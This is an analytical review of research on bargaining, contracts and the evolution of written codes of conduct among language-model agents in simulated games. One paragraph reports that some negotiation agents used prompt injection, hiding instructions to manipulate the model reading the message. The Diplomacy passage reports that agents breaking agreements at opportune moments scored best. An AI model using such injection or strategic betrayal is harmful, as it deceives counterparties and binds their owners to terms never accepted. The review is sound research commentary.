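In explicit bargaining, agents can discuss several games at once and trade a concession in one for a concession in another. Suppose A and B play two games and must choose one rule for each. If they don't agree on a rule, both get 0 in that game.

| | Balanced rule | Lopsided rule |
|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **Second game** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |

If the agents bargain over each game separately, the Nash solution is the balanced rule both times, because the product of the agents' gains is 4 under that rule and 0 under the lopsided one. Each agent gets 4 in total. If they bargain over both games together, they can choose from four packages.

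| Rules for the first and second games | Total payoffs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, balanced | 4, 4 | 16 |
| Lopsided, balanced | 7, 2 | 14 |
| Balanced, lopsided | 2, 7 | 14 |
| Lopsided, lopsided | 5, 5 | 25 |

The best package combines two rules that look unfair on their own, and it gives each agent 5 instead of 4. If the agents bargained over each game separately, they would get only about 4.17 each, even if they could mix the two rules within each game. Someone who judged the code one game at a time would reject both rules, so a society's bargain has to be judged across all its games together.

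But the package is harder to keep than the balanced rules. If the agents play the games in order, A can collect its 5 from the first, then refuse to play the second under the lopsided rule and offer the balanced one instead. B does better to accept 2 than to get nothing, so A ends up with 7 and B with 2. If B expects this, it will not agree to the package.

Repetition can solve the problem. If the agents play both games every round, and return to separate bargaining for good after a breach, A keeps the agreement when

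$$\frac{5}{1-\delta} \ge 7 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

This is the linkage of the multichannel games, except that the agents have agreed on it in advance.

### What makes an agreement binding?

An agreement binds agents if they would do worse by breaking it than by keeping it. Some agreements, such as one on a message format, need no enforcement because they only help agents choose among equilibria. Madmoun and Lahlou tested a similar case by having language models play a Stag Hunt with four players. Letting the models send one word before choosing raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. The messages were not binding, but a model that expected the others to hunt stag did best by joining them.

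Promises alone don't remove the temptation to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents sign formal contracts that transfer reward from one agent to another under stated conditions. In the file-sharing game, for instance, the programs could agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector transfers 3 units of reward to the cooperator.

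| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each program now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both gain by signing, since without the contract they would defect and get 1 each. Because both cooperate, neither ever has to pay. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every equilibrium that rests only on credible threats achieves the highest total payoff. They also tested contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

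A contract with a high total payoff can still leave one side with very little. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can charge B a signing fee of just under 2 for the file-sharing contract. B would get slightly more than the 1 it gets without a contract, and A would get almost 5. Contracts make cooperation possible, but how the two sides divide the gains depends on the disagreement point and on who makes the offer.

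In these simulations, the program that runs the game also enforces the contracts, so agents cannot refuse to pay. Outside a simulation, a platform might require a deposit from each agent, or a court might hold the agent's owner responsible. Either would need reliable evidence of what the agent did, so contracts would not deter breaches that nobody can detect.

Agents can also enforce agreements themselves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, a game in which players form and break alliances. Agents that could agree on joint plans beat agents that couldn't, but those that broke their agreements at the right moment did better still. When other agents punished violators, breaking agreements became much less attractive.

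Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, without a fixed list of demands or contracts. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents that then took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share. The models negotiated individual deals, so the results are better evidence of how they bargain than of which standing rules they would adopt.

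Some agents in the competition used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the model that reads it. The bargaining models have no equivalent, because their agents always know what they want, though they may misjudge what others will demand. Reliable enforcement would make the problem worse, since it would also hold a manipulated agent to terms that its owner would never have accepted.

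## Can language-model agents write, vote on and evolve their own code?

In the bargaining models, agents choose from demands or contracts that a researcher fixed in advance. Language models can also write the rules. In some experiments the agents propose rules and vote on them, and in others a search program outside the society writes them.

### Evolving a written code

Kumar and colleagues ran their search in a simulated world where six agents, all copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B, move around a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. Three agents collect wood for a shelter, and the other three stone and gems for a market. An agent sees only the squares next to it and takes one action a turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six survive.

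The stability score of a society is

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the average completion of the two projects, $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end, and $C$ is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Since $V$ can't exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search started from a code instructing agents to sabotage their opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. In each iteration, a language model read an existing code along with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a new version. The program tested that version in two simulations and based further changes on the more successful codes. After 30 iterations, Kumar and colleagues compared the best code with three others over ten runs each.

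| Code | Score | Project completion | Survivors | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% |

The evolved code has seven rules, listed here in order of priority.

| Priority | Rule | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
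| 1 | Deposit First | Deposit any resource the team needs before doing anything else |
| 2 | Survival Focus | Keep its own deposits above those of the lowest teammate |
| 3 | Gather & Deposit | Gather a needed resource when standing on one and carrying none |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | Head for whatever the team lacks most, avoiding squares that teammates are heading for |
| 5 | Share Resources | Give any surplus to nearby teammates |
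| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | Send a message only about a square with at least two needed resources |
| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | Attack or steal only if attacked in the same turn |

These rules serve the optimiser's objective better than the agents' interests. The guidance for the last rule gives protecting the score as a reason to avoid conflict, although the score matters only for the search. A whole team can't follow the second rule, because someone always has the fewest deposits. The code tripled production compared with "helpful, harmless, honest" but saved no more agents, so a society that cared only about how many of its members survived would have had no reason to prefer it.

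### Why did the agents stop talking?

Under the code "helpful, harmless, honest", 62.2% of the agents' actions were social, mostly sending messages. Under the evolved code, only 0.9% were social, and the share of productive actions rose from 24.8% to 84.1%. In one 40-turn run with the evolved code, the agents sent three messages, all about the same patch of stone.

Kumar and colleagues argue that agents with the same strict priorities can predict one another and don't need to talk. For instance, an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood knows the teammate will deposit it. Another, simpler explanation is that sending a message used up the whole turn. The honesty rule required agents to share what they knew about resources but set no limit on how often. One agent carrying wood announced its find instead of depositing it.

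In a later version of the grid, Niranjani and colleagues let agents send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. Groups with no code completed 62% of their projects. That version also ran longer, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result makes it risky to conclude that agents generally coordinate better without messages.

### How much did the search add?

Kumar and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that a model can't match evolution by writing a code in one attempt, because Claude never saw the score. They described the grid, the actions and the eliminations in its prompt, but told it that the game had no explicit winner and that the projects might or might not be completed. They also told it that agents could carry only one resource at a time, although the simulation set no limit. The evolutionary search, by contrast, received the results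 of every code it rewrote. A fairer test would give Claude the scoring formula and let it revise its rules after seeing them in use.

They also tested whether evolving several populations of codes in parallel helps. Three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. Two searches with three populations, which exchanged their best codes every five iterations, reached 0.530 and 0.577. The worst search got stuck on a code under which agents spent 65% of their actions on messages and other social acts. Separate populations may help a search escape from such a code, since another population can supply a better one.

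However, according to the published algorithm, a search with three populations also tests three times as many codes, using about 180 simulations instead of 60. The extra testing alone could explain the better results. Five searches are too few to tell, especially since the best single-population search did slightly better than one of the three-population searches.

The published description of the grid also can't be quite right. The two projects need 300 units of material, and an agent supposedly gathers one unit per turn. Because agents are eliminated, the six have at most 180 turns between them, so they could not have completed 91% of the projects even if they had spent every turn gathering. The ranking of the four codes is still informative because they all ran in the same simulator, but other researchers would have trouble reproducing the scores from the description.

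### Voting against evolution

Niranjani and colleagues compared evolved codes with codes the agents wrote for themselves. Their experiment again used six copies of GPT-OSS-120B and an Overseer, but in three games: a grid, a public goods game and a trading game. In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round, and whatever the agents put into the pool grows by half. An agent can also spend one token to destroy three of another agent's tokens. In the trading game, each agent has its own stock of goods and a private list of what it needs.

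Voting groups started without rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the agents voted on them without debate. Amendments that won a majority became part of the code. For the evolved codes, the researchers ran Kumar and colleagues' search on each game beforehand and kept the winning code unchanged for the whole run. The table shows average stability scores over ten runs.

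| Game | No code | Voted code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Evolution clearly beat voting in the grid and the public goods game. Voting was significantly better than no code only in the public goods game. In trading, none of the differences was significant. Whether an agent should accept a trade depends on what it holds and needs, so a general rule can add little. The score also counted rejected offers as conflict, which may have skewed the search towards accepting offers. Under the evolved trading code, agents were to reject an offer only if they couldn't supply what was requested.

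The grid scores aren't comparable with those in the first study. This grid ran for 80 turns, so the Overseer eventually removed everyone and the highest possible score was 0.5. The evolved grid code may also not have been discovered independently. Its seven rules have the same names, in the same order, as those in the first study, although the search supposedly began with a blank code.

### When the evolved code became the worst

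The evolved code for the public goods game tells agents to contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish someone who contributed less, and announce that they will contribute. These rules suit a pool that grows. Niranjani and colleagues then applied the same code to a pool that returned exactly what the agents put in (a multiplier of 1) and to one that lost a quarter of it (0.75). They also tested agents without a code and agents that voted on one under the new multipliers.

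To read the results, one has to know how the score treats productivity. It divides the agents' average wealth by what each would have earned over 40 rounds if everyone had contributed everything *at the same multiplier*. Full contributors earn 15 tokens a round when the multiplier is 1.5 and only 7.5 when it is 0.75, but the benchmark falls by half as well. The Overseer's eliminations mean that the average agent plays 30 of the 40 rounds, so full contributors always have a productivity of 0.75. Their score is

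$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.475$$

at any multiplier. The first two columns of results below apply the same formula to groups in which nobody punishes and everyone contributes nothing or everything. The others are averages from the experiment.

| Multiplier | Nobody contributes | Everyone contributes | No code | Voted code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.350 | 0.475 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
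| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved code's score stayed steady even though its followers' income fell by half. At a multiplier of 0.75, they could have kept ten tokens a round by contributing nothing, but they followed the code and earned about 7.5. The ranking within each row is valid because all the groups in a row have the same benchmark, so the evolved code did fall from best to worst. Voting groups, which wrote their rules while playing under the new multiplier, did better than the others at 0.75 but still scored well below the 0.6 they could have reached.

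The search tested codes only with a multiplier of 1.5, so it didn't reward adaptability. "Contribute everything if the multiplier is above 1" would have earned the same score in every test as "contribute everything". The experiment also compares a code that nobody could change with codes that agents could amend every ten rounds, so the fault may lie in preventing changes to the rules rather than in evolving them. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a code and then letting agents amend it, but didn't try this.

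### Why did no group vote for punishment?

None of the 30 voting groups proposed a rule that agents should give up something of their own to punish others. Niranjani and colleagues think that groups of agents that govern themselves are reluctant to punish their own members. They believe this explains much of why evolution did better, since punishment can sustain cooperation when agents respond to it.

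Reluctance is hard to reconcile with the rest of what the groups wrote, because the researchers counted some kind of penalty in 29 of the 30 voted codes. Under one grid code, for example, any agent that contributed too little would lose part of its resource share. The penalties required an enforcer, but no part of the simulation carried them out.

The prompts may explain this better. The prompt that asked agents for amendments left out the option to punish and the stability score, while the optimiser's prompt described both, including what an agent gives up to punish. Also, only ten of the 30 groups played the public goods game, the one game with an action designed for punishing. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what agents would propose if reminded of the tools they had.

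Groups also punished without any rule requiring it. When the multiplier is 1, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, because every token is returned. Only punishment can lower it, by four tokens for each one spent. The lost wealth implies that groups without a code spent about 58 tokens a run on punishment, voting groups about 11, and groups with the evolved code almost none. (The paper lists conflict in this game as zero, but the scores it reports are too low for that to be true.) At the original multiplier of 1.5, groups without a code did worse than they would have by contributing nothing and punishing no one.

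This also raises doubts about how much the evolved punishment rule achieved. Nearly all the agents contributed, so they rarely punished anyone. The threat of punishment may have made them contribute, but models that follow written instructions may simply have obeyed the rule to contribute ten tokens. A run without the punishment rule would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Learning from others and voting together

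A search program chose the winning rules in the evolved codes. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, which they presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, the agents do all the choosing. Ten agents fish in a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch depends on its effort and on how many fish are left. If $R$ fish remain after a round, the stock then grows by

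$$rR\left(1-\frac{R}{300}\right).$$

The fish population grows fastest when the lake is half full. In the rich lake ($r=0.6$), agents can take at most 45 fish a round indefinitely, while in the harsh one ($r=0.2$) they can take only 15. Agents have to work out these limits from experience, because the prompts don't include the growth formula.

Each agent starts with a maxim, either altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish, such as taking as much as possible before others do. After fishing, agents can punish one another. They read about other agents' efforts and payoffs, revise their own maxims, and each propose a rule for the community. They vote on the proposals, and the winning rule appears in every agent's prompt for the next round. A run ends when the fish run out, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

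The rules changed as the agents learned. In one group of DeepSeek-R1 agents, the first rule required everyone to fish at full effort. By round 10 the limit was 0.6, and by round 40 the agents had added a common pool to keep everyone alive. The last rule set a strict range of effort with penalties and singled out two agents for support. This shows that a group can vote for some form of sanctions. GPT-4o agents lowered their limit more slowly and ended at 0.6 or less. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer than groups of any other model and often reached the 50-round limit. Model choice explained 28% of the variation in survival there, while the mix of altruistic and selfish maxims explained only 2%.

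Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about other agents, or both. They did this with three models, in both lakes and with different starting maxims.

| Agents vote on a rule | Agents learn from others | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.2 |
| No | Yes | 17.6 |
| Yes | No | 27.1 |
| Yes | Yes | about 23 |

The paper doesn't report the last figure, but it follows from the average over all four conditions, which was 21.0. Voting seems to account for most of the improvement, and learning from others may have reversed some of it, perhaps because the agent that overfishes looks the most successful until the lake is empty. But results differed widely between models. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

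The results are less informative about enforcement, because agents lose no payoff by punishing under the published parameters. This removes the free-rider problem that undermined the norm in Axelrod's simulations.

### Laws that enforce themselves

In both voting experiments, agents wrote rules that others could ignore. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) instead had agents write their laws as short programs. Five agents shared a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. A law could limit catches, fine agents, move fish between their accounts or expel a member. The system tested each proposal on a copy of the game and showed voters the results. If a majority approved, the system applied the law automatically in every later round.

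The experiment used eight models and three levels of scarcity, with 40 runs for each combination of scarcity and governance. The table shows how many groups reached the end without anyone starving. Expelled members don't count as starving, so a group could succeed by this measure after expelling some members.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
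| Just enough for five, if they save early on | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Not enough for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the richest fishery was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons ($p = 0.21$), and the other two showed no significant gain. In the poorest fishery, the sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 fish, exactly enough for four agents. Across all three fisheries, 16.9% of proposals would have immediately expelled a named member, but agents passed only 1.6% of these, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches.

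The proposals were also harsher than necessary. Of the 118 that named members to expel from the poorest fishery, 91 named at least two, even though expelling one could have been enough. The agents named for expulsion voted in favour 6% of the time, and the others 18%.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote helped only a little, with 15% of groups in the poorest fishery avoiding starvation. A common reserve of 100 fish, which agents could distribute by law, raised the figure to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason for longer also raised it to 27.5%, but all of those successful groups had expelled a member.

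Rehm then put one law to a vote in different forms. Agents approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named the member the law would expel at once, and 54.7% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Most of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked it.

A separate test shows that these votes may depend little on settled preferences. Under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Whoever writes the prompt can decide much of what a society of agents enacts, even if the agents draft every law and cast every vote.

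The voting procedure also affects which changes pass, and so far designers have chosen it. Agents in *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town, start with a constitution that they can amend if at least 70% of all agents vote in favour. In a town of ten, any four agents can block a change that the other six want.

### Rival codes and other games

Kumar and colleagues evolved their grid code for agents that all followed it. A follow-up paper, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), tested the code against a hostile group on a larger grid. Three Blue agents used the original code, while a search rewrote the code of three Red agents to maximise Red's lead over Blue. Red never got ahead in 30 generations and trailed by 0.27 on average.

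Blue's code may have looked robust because the search never found the obvious strategy of walking up to agents and attacking them. In a related test, a 20-line program that did this killed all three Blue agents by turn 8. The evolved code allows an agent to fight back only in the turn in which someone attacks it, which is little protection against an opponent that only attacks.

The follow-up also shows that the rules depend strongly on which score the search rewards. Red began with hostile rules, but when the search rewarded only Red's own score, Red became a second productive group and largely left Blue alone. It became a real opponent only when the search rewarded its lead over Blue.

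Kumar, Singh and colleagues also evolved rival codes in a public goods game, one starting from cooperation and the other from free-riding. Both groups ended with scores of about 0.78 at each of four multipliers. All four multipliers were above 1, so the experiment didn't cover the conditions in which Niranjani and colleagues' code failed. A high score also doesn't show that a group cooperates. When the search rewarded Red only for harming Blue, Red scored about 0.8 with a code that started from the rule never to contribute. Most of these results come from single searches.

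None of the studies tested an evolved code in a game other than the one it evolved in. Most of the evolved rules couldn't be applied in another game because they name actions specific to one game, such as "deposit first" or "contribute ten tokens". "Helpful, harmless, honest" applies to all three games, but on the grid it scored less than half as much as the evolved code. A search that scored each code in several games might find rules that are more general than the evolved ones but more specific than "helpful, harmless, honest", such as contributing only when the group gains from it.

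## Does a code last when agents are copied, replaced and invaded?

Most of the experiments with written codes ended before newcomers joined the society. In a longer-lived society, users copy agents that do well and replace those that do badly, and developers release new versions. Newcomers can openly oppose a code, as committed minorities do when they hold out for a different convention. But a cooperative code can also decay without opposition, because agents that stop enforcing it may do as well as everyone else.

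### How cooperation erodes from within

Suppose every agent in a society plays tit for tat in the file-sharing game, and after each round there is a 90% chance of another. Two agents then play ten rounds on average. Some newcomers are unconditional cooperators, which always send their file, and others are defectors, which never do. The table shows the average total that the agent on the left earns over a series of rounds.

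| | Against tit for tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone defector earns 14 while the residents earn 30, so defection doesn't spread. A lone unconditional cooperator earns 30, the same as the residents, because both cooperate in every round. Its share of the population rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. Most such newcomers die out. But if 100 agents take turns copying one another at random, a single unconditional cooperator's strategy has a 1 in 45 chance of spreading to 45 agents before it disappears, and new unconditional cooperators keep arriving.

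Let $u$ be the share of unconditional cooperators. A rare defector earns more than the residents when

$$14(1-u) + 50u > 30, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad u > \tfrac{16}{36} \approx 44\%.$$

Defectors can invade above this level, but they may not take over. They earn most of their payoff from unconditional cooperators, whose numbers then fall. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit for tat earns more than defection as long as it makes up at least 6% of the population. If 1% of the agents are defectors and the rest are split evenly between tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, then under the continuous form of the replicator dynamics, defectors peak at about 4% and die out, leaving unconditional cooperators at about 37%. The share of unconditional cooperators therefore has to drift well past 44% before defectors can take over for good.

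A code of conduct among software agents could erode faster than it would by drift alone. Tit for tat needs memory and a retaliation routine, and a developer might delete that routine because it never runs. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes a model in which tit for tat earns slightly less than unconditional cooperation because it is more complex. Selection therefore favours unconditional cooperators, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection.

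### Why no pure strategy is safe

In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that no pure strategy, including tit for tat, is evolutionarily stable. A pure strategy is one that never chooses at random.

A pure strategy in a repeated game cannot meet Maynard Smith's definition of evolutionary stability, which requires the resident strategy to earn strictly more than a newcomer when playing against at least one of the two. Two copies of a pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A newcomer can make the same moves and differ only in how it would respond if someone departed from that sequence. Since nobody does, the resident and the newcomer earn the same against each other and against their own kind.

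Boyd and Lorberbaum used a different condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets out. It allows a newcomer to tie with the resident, but not to do better than the resident against any third strategy. Tit for tat fails this test too. It ties with tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Suppose a few other agents play suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Tit for tat and these agents retaliate against each other endlessly, and tit for tat earns about 23.7 on average. Tit for two tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27, so it can spread. An agent that defects every other round can then exploit tit for two tats without triggering retaliation.

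García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain how such ties bring down a code. In an "indirect invasion", a neutral newcomer spreads by random drift and lets in a second newcomer that could not have invaded alone. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that every equilibrium can be invaded this way if the game is likely enough to continue.

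This includes the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Suspicious tit for tat always defects against a defector, so it earns the same as the defectors and can spread among them by drift. An agent that cooperates in its first two rounds and then copies its partner earns slightly less than the residents against defectors, but it establishes lasting cooperation with suspicious tit for tat. With the payoffs above, this agent can invade once about 10% of the society plays suspicious tit for tat.

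García and van Veelen also simulated agents controlled by finite automata, like those of Bednar and Page but with no limit on the number of states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's action or change a transition. Populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the moves out of an equilibrium in populations of more than 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends more on which new strategies tend to appear.

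Even so, a given code need not collapse soon. Stable linked strategies, for instance, outlasted many more random newcomers than unlinked ones did. The result also assumes that any strategy can eventually enter the population, which a platform could prevent by checking programs before admitting them.

### Reputation and punishment can drift too

The reputation rules known as the leading eight are stable when everyone judges donors in the same way, but agents could also change how they judge. García and Traulsen discuss a model with 64 combinations of four rules for whom to help and 16 for assessing donors. Agents that act alike but judge differently can earn the same, so their assessment rules drift. Simulated populations cooperated at a high level when the assessment rule was fixed as stern judging, but cooperation collapsed when the rule could evolve.

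The results of punishment models can depend just as much on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen compare three versions of a public goods game in which agents can stay out and take a small, safe payoff.

| Who can punish | Number of strategies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only contributors, and they can punish only free-riders | 4 | Cooperation backed by punishment is common |
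| Any participant can punish any other participant | 9 | Much the same under strong selection |
| Everyone, including agents that stay out, can punish and be punished | 24 | Cooperation collapses |

A simulation in which a code resists invasion is therefore evidence only about the invaders it included. In Morales and colleagues' traffic tests, every newcomer used one of the rules the system had already written, so the tests don't show whether the code would resist newcomers with other rules.

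### Why mistakes can protect a code

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* gives an exception to Boyd and Lorberbaum's result. If agents always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes create occasions for retaliation, so an agent that would never retaliate no longer earns the same as one that would.

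Tit for tat doesn't meet this condition. If its partner defects by mistake, retaliating starts a cycle of alternating defections worth about 26.3 to the retaliator, while overlooking the mistake is worth 30. Constant defection does meet it, because defecting is always the best reply to an agent that always defects, whatever happened before. Mistakes can therefore stabilize a bad code as well as a good one.

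The same reasoning helps explain why Axelrod's norm lasted longer when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation to defect. If nobody breaks a code, selection can't favor the agents who enforce it.

### Language-model agents over ten generations

Language models write new strategies after reading old ones, rather than mutating them at random, so they might avoid this kind of erosion or speed it up. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, was an early test with three models from 2024.

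Twelve copies of one model each began with ten units of a resource and played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, so none could repay a favour or a slight directly. The donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The process continued for ten generations.

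Over five runs with each model, average resources rose across generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell for GPT-4o and showed no steady trend for Gemini 1.5 Flash, where several runs improved and then crashed. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid mutual defection, although five runs are too few to establish what that level is.

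Claude's advantage may have come partly from how it wrote new strategies. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. One Claude strategy from the first generation began by donating 40%, and one from the tenth 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o strategies began with 20% and 6%. This fits García and van Veelen's view that the source of new strategies matters, but Vallinder and Hughes did not test this tendency separately by putting new agents into an unchanged population.

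Selection also favoured generosity more often among Claude agents. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors had given more than the agents that died out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Information about earlier partners seems to have helped. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. A longer record gives a donor some chance of telling a justified refusal from a selfish one, a distinction the leading eight also require.

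Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14.3% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did it in 0.06% and ended up richer than without the option. The threat alone may have helped them, but the difference could also be chance.

### Selfish strategies in large groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied selection over a much longer period. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in ordinary language and then turn them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Because the programs ran without further model calls, the researchers could simulate 512 users for 2,000 generations.

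Each user chose a model and an attitude, and received a random strategy of that type. Users played in groups of four or 64. Each then compared their payoff with a random peer's, and was more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more. A small share switched at random.

The simulations covered three games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions were doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, agents harvested a resource that regrew. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest. All figures are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

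| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low in every game. Small groups did much better, even when many users were selfish. In groups of four playing the common pool game, 41% of users had selfish Gemini strategies, and these strategies managed the resource well.

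Willis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to group selection. If half the users are collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective users, who then do very well together. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero. But one of their checks counts against this explanation. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, yet the share of collective users in small groups barely changed.

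The incentives offer a more direct explanation. An agent that contributes one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Others also notice its choice more easily in a small group. If one of four agents stops contributing, each of the others sees a third of its opponents defect and may stop too. In a group of 64, a single defection hardly changes the total.

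Cooperation in small groups also depended partly on weak selection. A user had only a 73% chance of copying a more successful peer even when their payoffs differed as much as possible, compared with 50% when the two had earned the same. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective users.

### Why did the two experiments end differently?

The contrast between the two studies is smaller than it first appears, since only one of Vallinder and Hughes's three models became reliably more generous, and not in every run. Where cooperation did grow, donors could see how a particular recipient had behaved and refuse to help only that agent. Willis and colleagues' agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't single out free-riders.

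The societies also differed in whether they could develop new strategies. Vallinder and Hughes's new agents read the survivors' strategies and could improve on them. Willis and colleagues' users copied only a model and an attitude, then drew from a pool of strategies that the models had written before the simulation began, so a population could change its mix of strategies but couldn't invent a better way of dealing with free-riders.

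The information agents had about when the game would end may also have mattered. Willis and colleagues' programs could take into account that each game had 20 rounds, and the selfish ones almost always defected in the last round. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be.

The comparison between groups of four and 64 is good evidence that group size matters, because everything else about the simulation stayed the same. It is harder to judge how much the other differences matter. Ten generations are also too few to show whether Claude's cooperation would have lasted. García and van Veelen make a similar point about early simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation appeared within 1,000 generations but the runs ended too soon to show whether it would collapse.

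### How newcomers learn a code

A code can also disappear because newcomers never learn it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) studied agents that work out the rules by watching others. In a small simulated world, the agents could eat apples, clean a river and pay one another. Apples grew back more slowly if agents picked too many or let the river get dirty. Some agents had roles, such as cleaner or farmer.

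A newcomer assumes that the others share some set of rules, and considers 68 candidates. It starts by giving each rule a 5% chance of being in force. After each observation, it updates the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the action if the rule holds}}{\text{chance of the action if it does not}}.$$

Suppose a newcomer repeatedly sees agents walk past apples on other agents' land, and each observation is twice as likely if there is a rule against taking them. If the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the rule exists, it needs nine such observations to reach 19 to 1, or 95% certainty.

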